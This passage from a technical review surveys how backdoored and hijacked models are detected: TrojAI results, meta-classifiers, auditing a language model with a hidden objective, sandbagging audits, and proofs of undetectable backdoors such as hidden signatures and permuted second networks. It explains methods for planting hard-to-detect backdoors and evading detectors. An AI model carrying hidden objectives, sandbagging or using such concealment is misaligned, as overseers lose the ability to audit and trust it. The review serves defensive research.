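| Patch that moves every label to the next one | 52 | 99 | 70 |
| Made by altering a finished model | 53 | 99 | 50 or less |
| Dormant until the user adapts the model | 84 | 93 | 50 or less |

These results suggest that the meta-classifier learns something more general than the single-label backdoors in its training set. Its AUC fell to between 81% and 90% when the shadow models also lacked the suspect model's architecture, though that test used a different task (telling dogs from cats) and far fewer shadow models. An adversary who knew the meta-classifier and its queries could always evade it by training the backdoored model to look clean. Xu and colleagues responded by giving the meta-classifier random weights that the adversary couldn't know and adjusting only the queries. This version's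 AUC ranged from 76% to 97% against adversaries who had prepared for it.

### What the TrojAI rounds found

Researchers usually test their detectors on models they trained themselves. The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019, tested detectors more strictly. NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models, released some for development, and kept the rest on NIST's servers. Research teams submitted detectors, which NIST ran on the hidden models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results, which are the best available comparison of backdoor detectors across many kinds of model.

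The table shows the highest AUC that any of three teams using trigger reconstruction achieved in each group of rounds.

| Models under test | Rounds | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–21 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Text classifiers for sentiment | 2021 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Models for other text tasks | 2021–22 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | 2022–23 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Image classifiers | 2022 | 0.86 |
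| Game-playing agents | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

Other teams in the same rounds often did much worse. In the February 2021 image round, for example, the three scores were 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still raise mostly false alarms when backdoored models are rare. If the scores of clean and backdoored models are normally distributed with the same spread, it detects about 63% of backdoored models at a false positive rate of 5%. If 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, only about 1 alarm in 80 would be correct.

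Those scores also come from detectors the teams had tuned for each round. When NIST ran image detectors on models from other rounds, many lost much of their advantage. One of the best detectors from the February 2021 round did poorly on both earlier rounds tested, while another team's submissions did well on one and reasonably on the other. The comparison used a measure that also penalises overconfidence, so it may exaggerate the loss. The programme's later analysis found that many detectors handled new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the characteristics of the trigger.

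Weaker backdoors had mixed effects on detection. For models that answer questions about a text, the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. For language models, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 on models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The test used only 12 models, so the scores are imprecise, but it shows that a perfect score can depend on how thoroughly the adversary trained the backdoor.

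The perfect scores also depended on the type of backdoor in these language models, which produced a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. The winning detector, BAIT, searches for the reply rather than the trigger. It appends each possible first word (or piece of a word) of the reply to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model then keeps producing the same continuation with high probability. A hijacked translator that hides different answers in its choice of small words has no fixed reply to find.

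Reese and colleagues report that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew, but it needs a lot of computing power. Analysing the weights directly is much faster, and usually involves calculating statistics for each layer and training a classifier on them, much as a meta-classifier is trained on models' answers. Weight analysis worked best on small models with plenty of clean and backdoored examples for comparison. They also found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one.

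Clean models caused persistent false alarms because they learn shortcuts from untampered data, such as associating cows with grass. The report calls these shortcuts "natural Trojans". It also describes large language models as an unsolved security problem, despite the perfect scores, because adversaries can use abstract ideas or the course of a conversation as triggers.

Detection was significantly easier when NIST had made the altered models by fine-tuning a single known model, because a detector could examine how the weights had changed. An auditor of a downloaded model can make the same comparison if the original is also available to download. Some of the change will come from honest fine-tuning, so the auditor still needs examples of how that alters the weights.

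### Why hijacking may escape these methods

TrojAI didn't test model hijacking, and its best method, trigger reconstruction, is poorly suited to detecting it. Reese and colleagues explain that the method assumes a consistent trigger that is small in the feature space. A model hijacked by Chameleon has no single trigger and no single target label, since disguised digits lead to ten different answers. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case, a backdoor that makes a model misclassify only one or a few chosen pictures. They report that existing detectors miss it because it has no trigger.

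A hijacked model might still have shortcuts that a search could find. Suppose that a faint 7, drawn the way the Camouflager draws it, pushes almost any photograph towards "horse". Neural Cleanse would overstate the size of this pattern. A mask of 0.1 over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture has a size of 102, which is larger than any pattern in the worked example, even though the change is hard to see. The total change in pixel values would be a fairer measure. The other nine labels would have similar shortcuts, so none would stand out, and the auditor would have to compare their sizes with those in clean models. All this assumes that the same faint 7 works on almost every photograph, which may not be true because the Camouflager adapts each digit to its cover.

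When a trigger works only on some classes, Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for each pair of original and target labels. This could expose a backdoor that moves every label to the next one, because all frog images with the trigger would be classified as horses. But it helps little against Chameleon, where a frog image can receive any of the ten labels.

Meta-classifiers look more promising because they don't assume a particular trigger or target. The one trained on single-label backdoors had an AUC of 99% on CIFAR-10 models whose backdoor led to ten different labels. However, every malicious input in that test contained a small patch, and the meta-classifier had already learned about patches from the shadow models. The version trained only on clean models needs no examples of the alteration, but its AUC on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 74%.

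There is also a theoretical reason to expect hijacking to be detectable. A team from Indiana University, whose work Reese and colleagues summarise, argues that a backdoor becomes easier to detect as its distribution of inputs and outputs moves further from the original task's. Teaching a model to read digits would seem to shift that distribution further than teaching it to respond to a white square. But the theory concerns how different the two tasks are, and a particular detector may measure something that the second task hardly affects.

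### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether these methods work on hijacking, researchers could train several hundred CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design in three groups:

- Clean models, trained with different random seeds.
- Models hijacked with Chameleon, with different second tasks, Camouflagers, covers, label codes and poison rates.
- Models trained on the same number of extra photographs, but with random labels and no hidden task.

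About nine in ten of Chameleon's planted pictures look mislabelled, so a detector might only be recognising models that learned from bad labels. Without the randomly labelled group, the researchers would mistake that for detecting a second task.

Researchers would then run Neural Cleanse and three meta-classifiers: one trained on backdoored models, one only on clean models, and one on hijacked models. They must test the last one on second tasks and attacks that weren't in its training set. For example, they could train it on models hijacked to read digits and letters, then test it on models hijacked to sort faces or poisoned with a distilled dataset. Otherwise, a good result might mean only that it recognises models that the Chameleon attack has hijacked to read digits.

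The results should include the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate as well as the AUC. If the detector flagged none of 300 held-out clean models, the false positive rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The computation seems manageable for a university laboratory, given that Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 small models in 14 hours on one GPU.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a secret second task can be detected from the trained model alone. He et al. tested defences on a traffic-sign classifier that they had hijacked to read house numbers, but all of the defences worked by cleaning up the pictures. Two filters left accuracy on house numbers above 90%. Two stronger methods reduced it to about 70%, but they also cut accuracy on traffic signs from 91% to 36% or less. The closest detector for finished models is probably Yang et al.'s, but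 it looks for a single hidden class, which is a simpler target than a second task with ten answers.

### Auditing a language model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested human auditors instead of an automatic detector. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included testing the model's behaviour, searching the training data and examining internal features. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

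The result is consistent with access helping, but it comes from one game with four teams. If access had made no difference and the teams were equally capable, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail was the one with the least access. The game also didn't test how much the weights help without the data, because no team had only the weights.

Some of the auditors examined internal features with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's features as a longer list of mostly zeros so that each remaining value is easier to interpret. This doesn't always work. Reese and colleagues report an experiment on a language model with the trigger "playfully". The active features differed between inputs with and without the word, but similar differences appeared between harmless inputs, so the researchers couldn't conclude that the autoencoder had found the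 backdoor.

Simpler tools did better when the researchers knew the trigger. The researchers averaged the internal features of inputs that set off a backdoor, did the same for inputs that didn't, and used the difference between the two averages to classify new inputs. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do this because they have no examples that set off the backdoor. Across the backdoors in 40 models, the best layer gave an average AUC of 0.935.

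Success in auditing a language model is weak evidence that an audit of a small classifier would succeed. An auditor can ask a language model open questions and get paragraphs in reply, whereas a small classifier may return only one of ten labels. A language model's hidden objective should also influence many ordinary answers, so an auditor has a fair chance of noticing its effects without a special input. Chameleon's second task, by contrast, appears only when the input contains a disguised digit. Finding that a language model can perform an unexpected task is also hardly suspicious, because general-purpose models can perform thousands of tasks.

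*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the same kind of game to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. This is closer to hijacking in that the auditor has to find an ability that ordinary tests don't reveal. But an auditor who suspects sandbagging usually knows which ability to test, whereas the owner of a hijacked classifier has to work out what the second task is.

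## What has been proved about undetectable changes

Cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can find some planted changes to a model. Experiments cannot show this, because a better detector might still catch a hijacked model that the tested one missed. The strongest of these proofs assume that the adversary trains the model, which gives far more control than an outsider gets by adding examples to the owner's data.

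### A signature hidden in the input

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. The supplier delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

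Their definition of undetectability compares this supplier with an honest one who follows the agreed training procedure. Let $d$ be a detector's detection rate on tampered models and $f$ its false positive rate on honest ones. The tampering is undetectable if every detector that runs in a feasible time satisfies

$$|d - f| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. With a long enough key, the detector does almost no better than guessing. Black-box undetectability covers detectors that can only query the model, and white-box undetectability also covers those that can read every weight.

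The black-box construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The supplier treats one part of each input as a message $w$, one bit as a chosen answer $y$, and another part as a possible signature $\sigma$. If $h$ is the honest model, the tampered model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

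Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the two models agree on them. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input where they differ. The theorem therefore holds if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

A common type of signature has 512 bits, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. The adversary could therefore store a signature in the lowest bits of 512 of those values, changing each by at most one level out of 256. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that seeing many signed inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make a new one.

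In this construction, the adversary chooses the answer in advance and learns nothing from it, so the change is a backdoor rather than a second task. The adversary can turn it into a second task by replacing $(-1)^y$ with the output of another classifier, $g(w)$, which might read handwritten digits. The argument still holds because the altered model differs from the honest one only on inputs with a valid signature. Someone who controls the finished model can therefore hide a complete second task from anyone who can only send queries.

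An auditor with the weights has a better chance of detecting the change, since the network must contain a part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that an inspection may reveal this part. Fine-tuning might not remove it, though, because they prove that an adversary can rewrite any network so that further training never changes it. The rewritten network gives the same answers as before, even if any single weight changes, so all the derivatives that training relies on are zero. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that nothing happened, but an adversary could perhaps protect only the part that checks signatures.

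### Undetectable even with the weights

The white-box theorem applies to a simpler kind of model, which uses random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, whose weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The adversary picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that every $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

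Without $k$, telling the weights apart from ordinary random numbers would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. That belief is still unproven, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out.

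The adversary can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and even show the owner the random numbers it used afterwards. Spectral methods will find nothing. But anyone who sees an altered input next to the original can subtract one from the other to get the secret $k$.

This theorem doesn't cover a second task, since reversing a yes-or-no answer tells the adversary nothing new. It also doesn't cover most networks in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the theorem applies only to a network with a single layer of random weights, and that it defines the detector's task by comparison with a known random distribution. A pretrained network has many layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of its weights.

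In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a straightforward use of indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, would be too weak for a white-box guarantee. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 construction that uses this technique to plant white-box backdoors in a class of neural networks and in language models, but calls the construction far from practical. The paper claims a stronger guarantee for its own backdoors, that no algorithm could detect them even with unlimited computing power.

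Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems don't cover an owner who trains the model, even if some of the training data is poisoned, because a data poisoner can't choose the weights, add a signature checker or replace the random numbers. They suggest that data poisoning attacks would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because spectral methods can find them. The attacks that suppress separation in the internal features weaken that argument, but they don't come with a proof of undetectability.

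The owner needs to control the whole training process, because someone who supplies only the random number generator could plant the white-box backdoor. An owner who outsources training could supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

### A second network in the same weights

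Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, hide a complete second classifier in the weights of the first. Their method, TrojanNet, uses a secret key to generate a permutation $\pi$, a new order for the weights within each layer. In the original order, the network might classify traffic signs, and in the secret order, house numbers. The adversary trains both at once by adding their losses:

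$$L = L_{\text{public}}(h) + L_{\text{secret}}(h_\pi)$$

Here $h_\pi$ is the network after the permutation. One ResNet-50 learned four tasks this way, each with its own key. It scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on house numbers, compared with 94.5% and 97.9% for networks trained on one task each.

The adversary can rearrange the weights only with access to the model file. TrojanNet therefore suits a spy smuggling a company's private model out inside a public one, the example Guo and colleagues give. It wouldn't help an adversary who can only query the owner's service, since the service runs the network with its weights in their original order.

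Guo and colleagues express detection as a yes-or-no problem called EXISTS-PERM. Given a network $h$, labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of the suspected task, a loss $\ell$ and a threshold $L$, is there a permutation for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\pi(x_i), y_i\big) < L\,?$$

They prove that this problem, EXISTS-PERM, is NP-complete. Checking a proposed permutation is easy, but a method that quickly solved every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. From this they conclude that detecting TrojanNet is computationally infeasible.

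NP-completeness concerns a problem's hardest cases, and the cases in these proofs are artificial linear models. One proof starts with a logic puzzle in which every clause, such as "A or B or not C", must have exactly one true part. Each clause becomes an input to the model, with the values 1, 1 and −1 in this example. The model's weights are 1 for each true variable and −1 for each false one. The weighted sum equals −1 only if exactly one part is true, so putting the weights in the right order solves the puzzle. An inspector with a ResNet-50 and some pictures of house numbers has a different problem, and the proof doesn't show that it is hard.

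Cryptography needs typical cases to be hard. The lattice result provides this, because a method that solved random cases of continuous learning with errors would also solve the hardest lattice problems. Guo and colleagues prove no such link between typical and worst cases. Their theorem also doesn't apply to detectors that look for something other than the permutation. For example, a network with batch normalisation needs a separate set of stored statistics for each key, and an inspector could notice the extra sets. Guo and colleagues suggest using group normalisation instead.

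A permutation of a network's weights that lets it perform a second task is poor evidence of secret training, because clean networks can have such permutations too. Guo and colleagues took networks trained only on a public task and rearranged their weights to resemble those of a network trained on another task. A clean CIFAR-100 network then classified CIFAR-10 with 90.6% accuracy. A TrojanNet trained on both tasks reached 92.8% according to the results table, though the text implies 91.8%. Across the six pairs of tasks tested, the clean networks came within 1.6 to 4.4 points of the TrojanNets, according to the tables.

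This is possible because a permutation fitted to the second task can contain much of the second classifier. One layer of a ResNet-50 has about $10^{152{,}336}$ possible orders, so choosing one can convey roughly 506,000 bits. A TrojanNet key has only a few hundred bits, too few to contain a classifier, so a better test would be to check whether any short key gives high accuracy. In a clean network, almost certainly no short key would. Trying every 256-bit key is impossible, but Guo and colleagues mention that the key could be a memorable password, so an inspector who knew the method and suspected the right task could try a list of common passwords.

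### Spare capacity and planted examples

Unlike the results so far, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers an owner who trains a two-class classifier on partly poisoned data. The adversary applies a fixed change, called a patch, to some examples and gives them the wrong label.

Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying the honest data correctly. For example, a linear classifier might compute $\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x)$ from three numbers, the third of which is always 0 in honest data. The weights $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 10)$ give the same answer for every honest example. With the second set, changing the third number to 1 makes the answer positive whenever the first two contribute more than −10. Honest data doesn't constrain the third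 weight, so the adversary can set it with planted examples.

A backdoor attack exists if and only if the capacity for patched inputs is nonzero. If the capacity is at least $k$, the adversary can carry out $k$ attacks at once with different patches, according to a later presentation of the theory in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025).

The number of planted examples needed depends on the type of model and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of honest data. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found in language models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single planted example can be enough in some settings.

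These theorems show that an attack can work, but they don't show that it is hidden. In the three-number example, the owner could find every planted example by looking for a nonzero third number. The one-poison paper does not address stealth and describes provably undetectable data poisoning as an open challenge.

Manoj and Blum describe the poisoned model as "learning two classifiers in one", which nearly describes hijacking, but their theorems cover only patches that lead to one target label. Spare capacity shows that a model could hold a second task, but not how many examples are needed to teach it.

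They also prove that an owner can sometimes detect poisoned data because training fails. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the honest classes with a gap on each side of the boundary, and the patch moves an example by no more than the width of that gap. A patched example then stays on its original side but has the opposite label. With enough of these examples, no classifier with an equally wide gap can fit all the training data, and this failure alerts the owner. The method requires honest data without labelling errors, because a single mislabelled picture could cause the same failure.

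They also proved that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to identifying the planted examples and deleting them. When these assumptions hold, an owner can't avoid the detection problem by choosing a training method that ignores poison, because that method would have to solve the same problem indirectly.

### Planted and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that every defence needs assumptions, but it supports this with examples rather than a proof. The researchers pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. Adding a hat to another picture then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". The altered pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. Unaltered data can also contain triggers, such as tennis balls in ImageNet,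 which trigger the label "tennis ball", and antlers in CIFAR-10, which push pictures towards "deer".

An owner who assumes nothing about honest data or the attack cannot distinguish a planted feature from any other feature. Owners usually know more than that, and the pictures Chameleon plants are much easier to question than a picture of a cat in a hat, because most of them look mislabelled.

The paper proposes its own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average score that models give to the correct label of examples with feature $\phi$, after training on $k$ other examples with it. The strength of the feature is how much one more example helps:

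$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

To estimate strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They prove that an exact search would identify all the planted examples if the trigger is strongest by a large enough margin and a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example accurately enough.

The exact search is NP-hard in general, but an approximate one worked fairly well, which illustrates why worst-case hardness is weak evidence about typical cases. In one test with 5% poison, a model trained without any defence classified 10.7% of marked pictures correctly. Accuracy on those pictures was 13.3% with spectral signatures and 83.7% with the new method. Across eight tests, the new method lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 2 to 3 points. An earlier method based on a different assumption did slightly better in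 six of the tests but much worse in one.

Hijacking could violate the assumption. In another test, with 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger's measured strength was almost zero because half of the planted examples were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference. The researchers had to use smaller random subsets of the data. Salem and colleagues planted 40,000 digits in their main experiments when 10,000 were enough, so using half of the data would cause the same problem. The guarantee also requires one feature to be clearly the strongest, and ten hidden digits might count as ten features of similar strength.

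*RPP* (2026) gives a guarantee for individual poisoned examples. The guarantee assumes that adding noise to a triggered picture lowers the probability of the target label, and it requires the trigger's size to meet a condition. It also concerns backdoors with a single target.

### What a defender can learn or remove

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) summarises a result by Christiano and colleagues about recognising inputs that trigger a backdoor. The adversary directly chooses a backdoored function from a known class, and the defender must flag the trigger when it arrives. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples, the defender can also flag triggers efficiently. For the much larger class of all circuits of feasible size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation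 is possible.

Kaneko argues that an adversary who poisons training data can't exploit this negative result. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The adversary chooses $V$, but the network has to learn it from labelled examples. If the network can learn from 10,000 examples to recognise triggers with at most 5% error, a defender with 10,000 examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers can run the same training and get an equally accurate recogniser. The adversary therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

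In one experiment, Kaneko used lists of 16 numbers and four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the planted backdoor separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both accuracies were about 50%, or chance. The attacked models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

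The proof requires the planted examples and later triggers to come from the same distribution, and the rule to reach the model only through the labels. It doesn't cover inputs that an adversary has optimised for training. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether one exists. The reasoning seems to extend to hijacking, since an owner with 10,000 labelled pictures of disguised digits could also train a network to read them. But the owner would first have to identify those pictures, which would already mean detecting the hijack.

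A defender who starts from the weights alone has a harder task, but can sometimes succeed. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the backdoor required several words to appear together. The defender used an existing trigger-reconstruction method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them according to the attacked model's responses. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger had one or two words, but with ten words, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

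An owner can also try to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Kaneko describes this approach, called oblivious defence, as the natural choice when a defender can't get representative triggers, citing later work by Goldwasser and colleagues. Their 2022 paper already includes a method for models with numerical outputs. The owner runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the adversary's change, the altered and original inputs get nearly the same average. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, but the method preserves accuracy only if the correct answers and the input distribution are smooth enough.

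The owner also has to know how large the adversary's changes can be. An adversary who knows the noise level can make larger changes, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Salem and colleagues' denoising experiment showed a similar trade-off.

The table compares the main results.

| Result | Who trains | Who holds the data | What is proved | Does it cover a second task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
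| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The adversary, or someone who can alter the finished model | Either side; the change needs no data | Queries can't reveal the change, if one-way functions exist | With a small extension |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The adversary, or someone who controls the random numbers | Both sides | Weights and data can't reveal the change, if lattice problems are hard | No, it only reverses a two-class answer |
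| Guo and colleagues | The adversary | The adversary; the inspector has examples of the suspected task | Finding a suitable permutation is NP-complete | Yes, but using it requires the weights |
| Manoj and Blum | The owner | The owner, including planted examples | Spare capacity allows a backdoor, and zero capacity rules it out | No, only one target label |
| *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* | The owner | The owner, including planted examples | An exact search finds the planted examples, if the trigger is clearly the strongest feature | No |
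| Christiano and colleagues, as summarised by Kaneko | Nobody; the adversary chooses the function | Not applicable | Defenders can flag triggers efficiently if the class of functions is efficiently learnable | Not as stated |
| Kaneko | The owner or the adversary, by a known procedure | The defender needs labelled triggers | A defender can learn any trigger rule that poisoned labels can teach | Not as stated |
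| Goldwasser and colleagues, averaging over noise | Anyone | The defence needs no training data | Averaging cancels small changes without detecting them | Only if the disguise is a small change |
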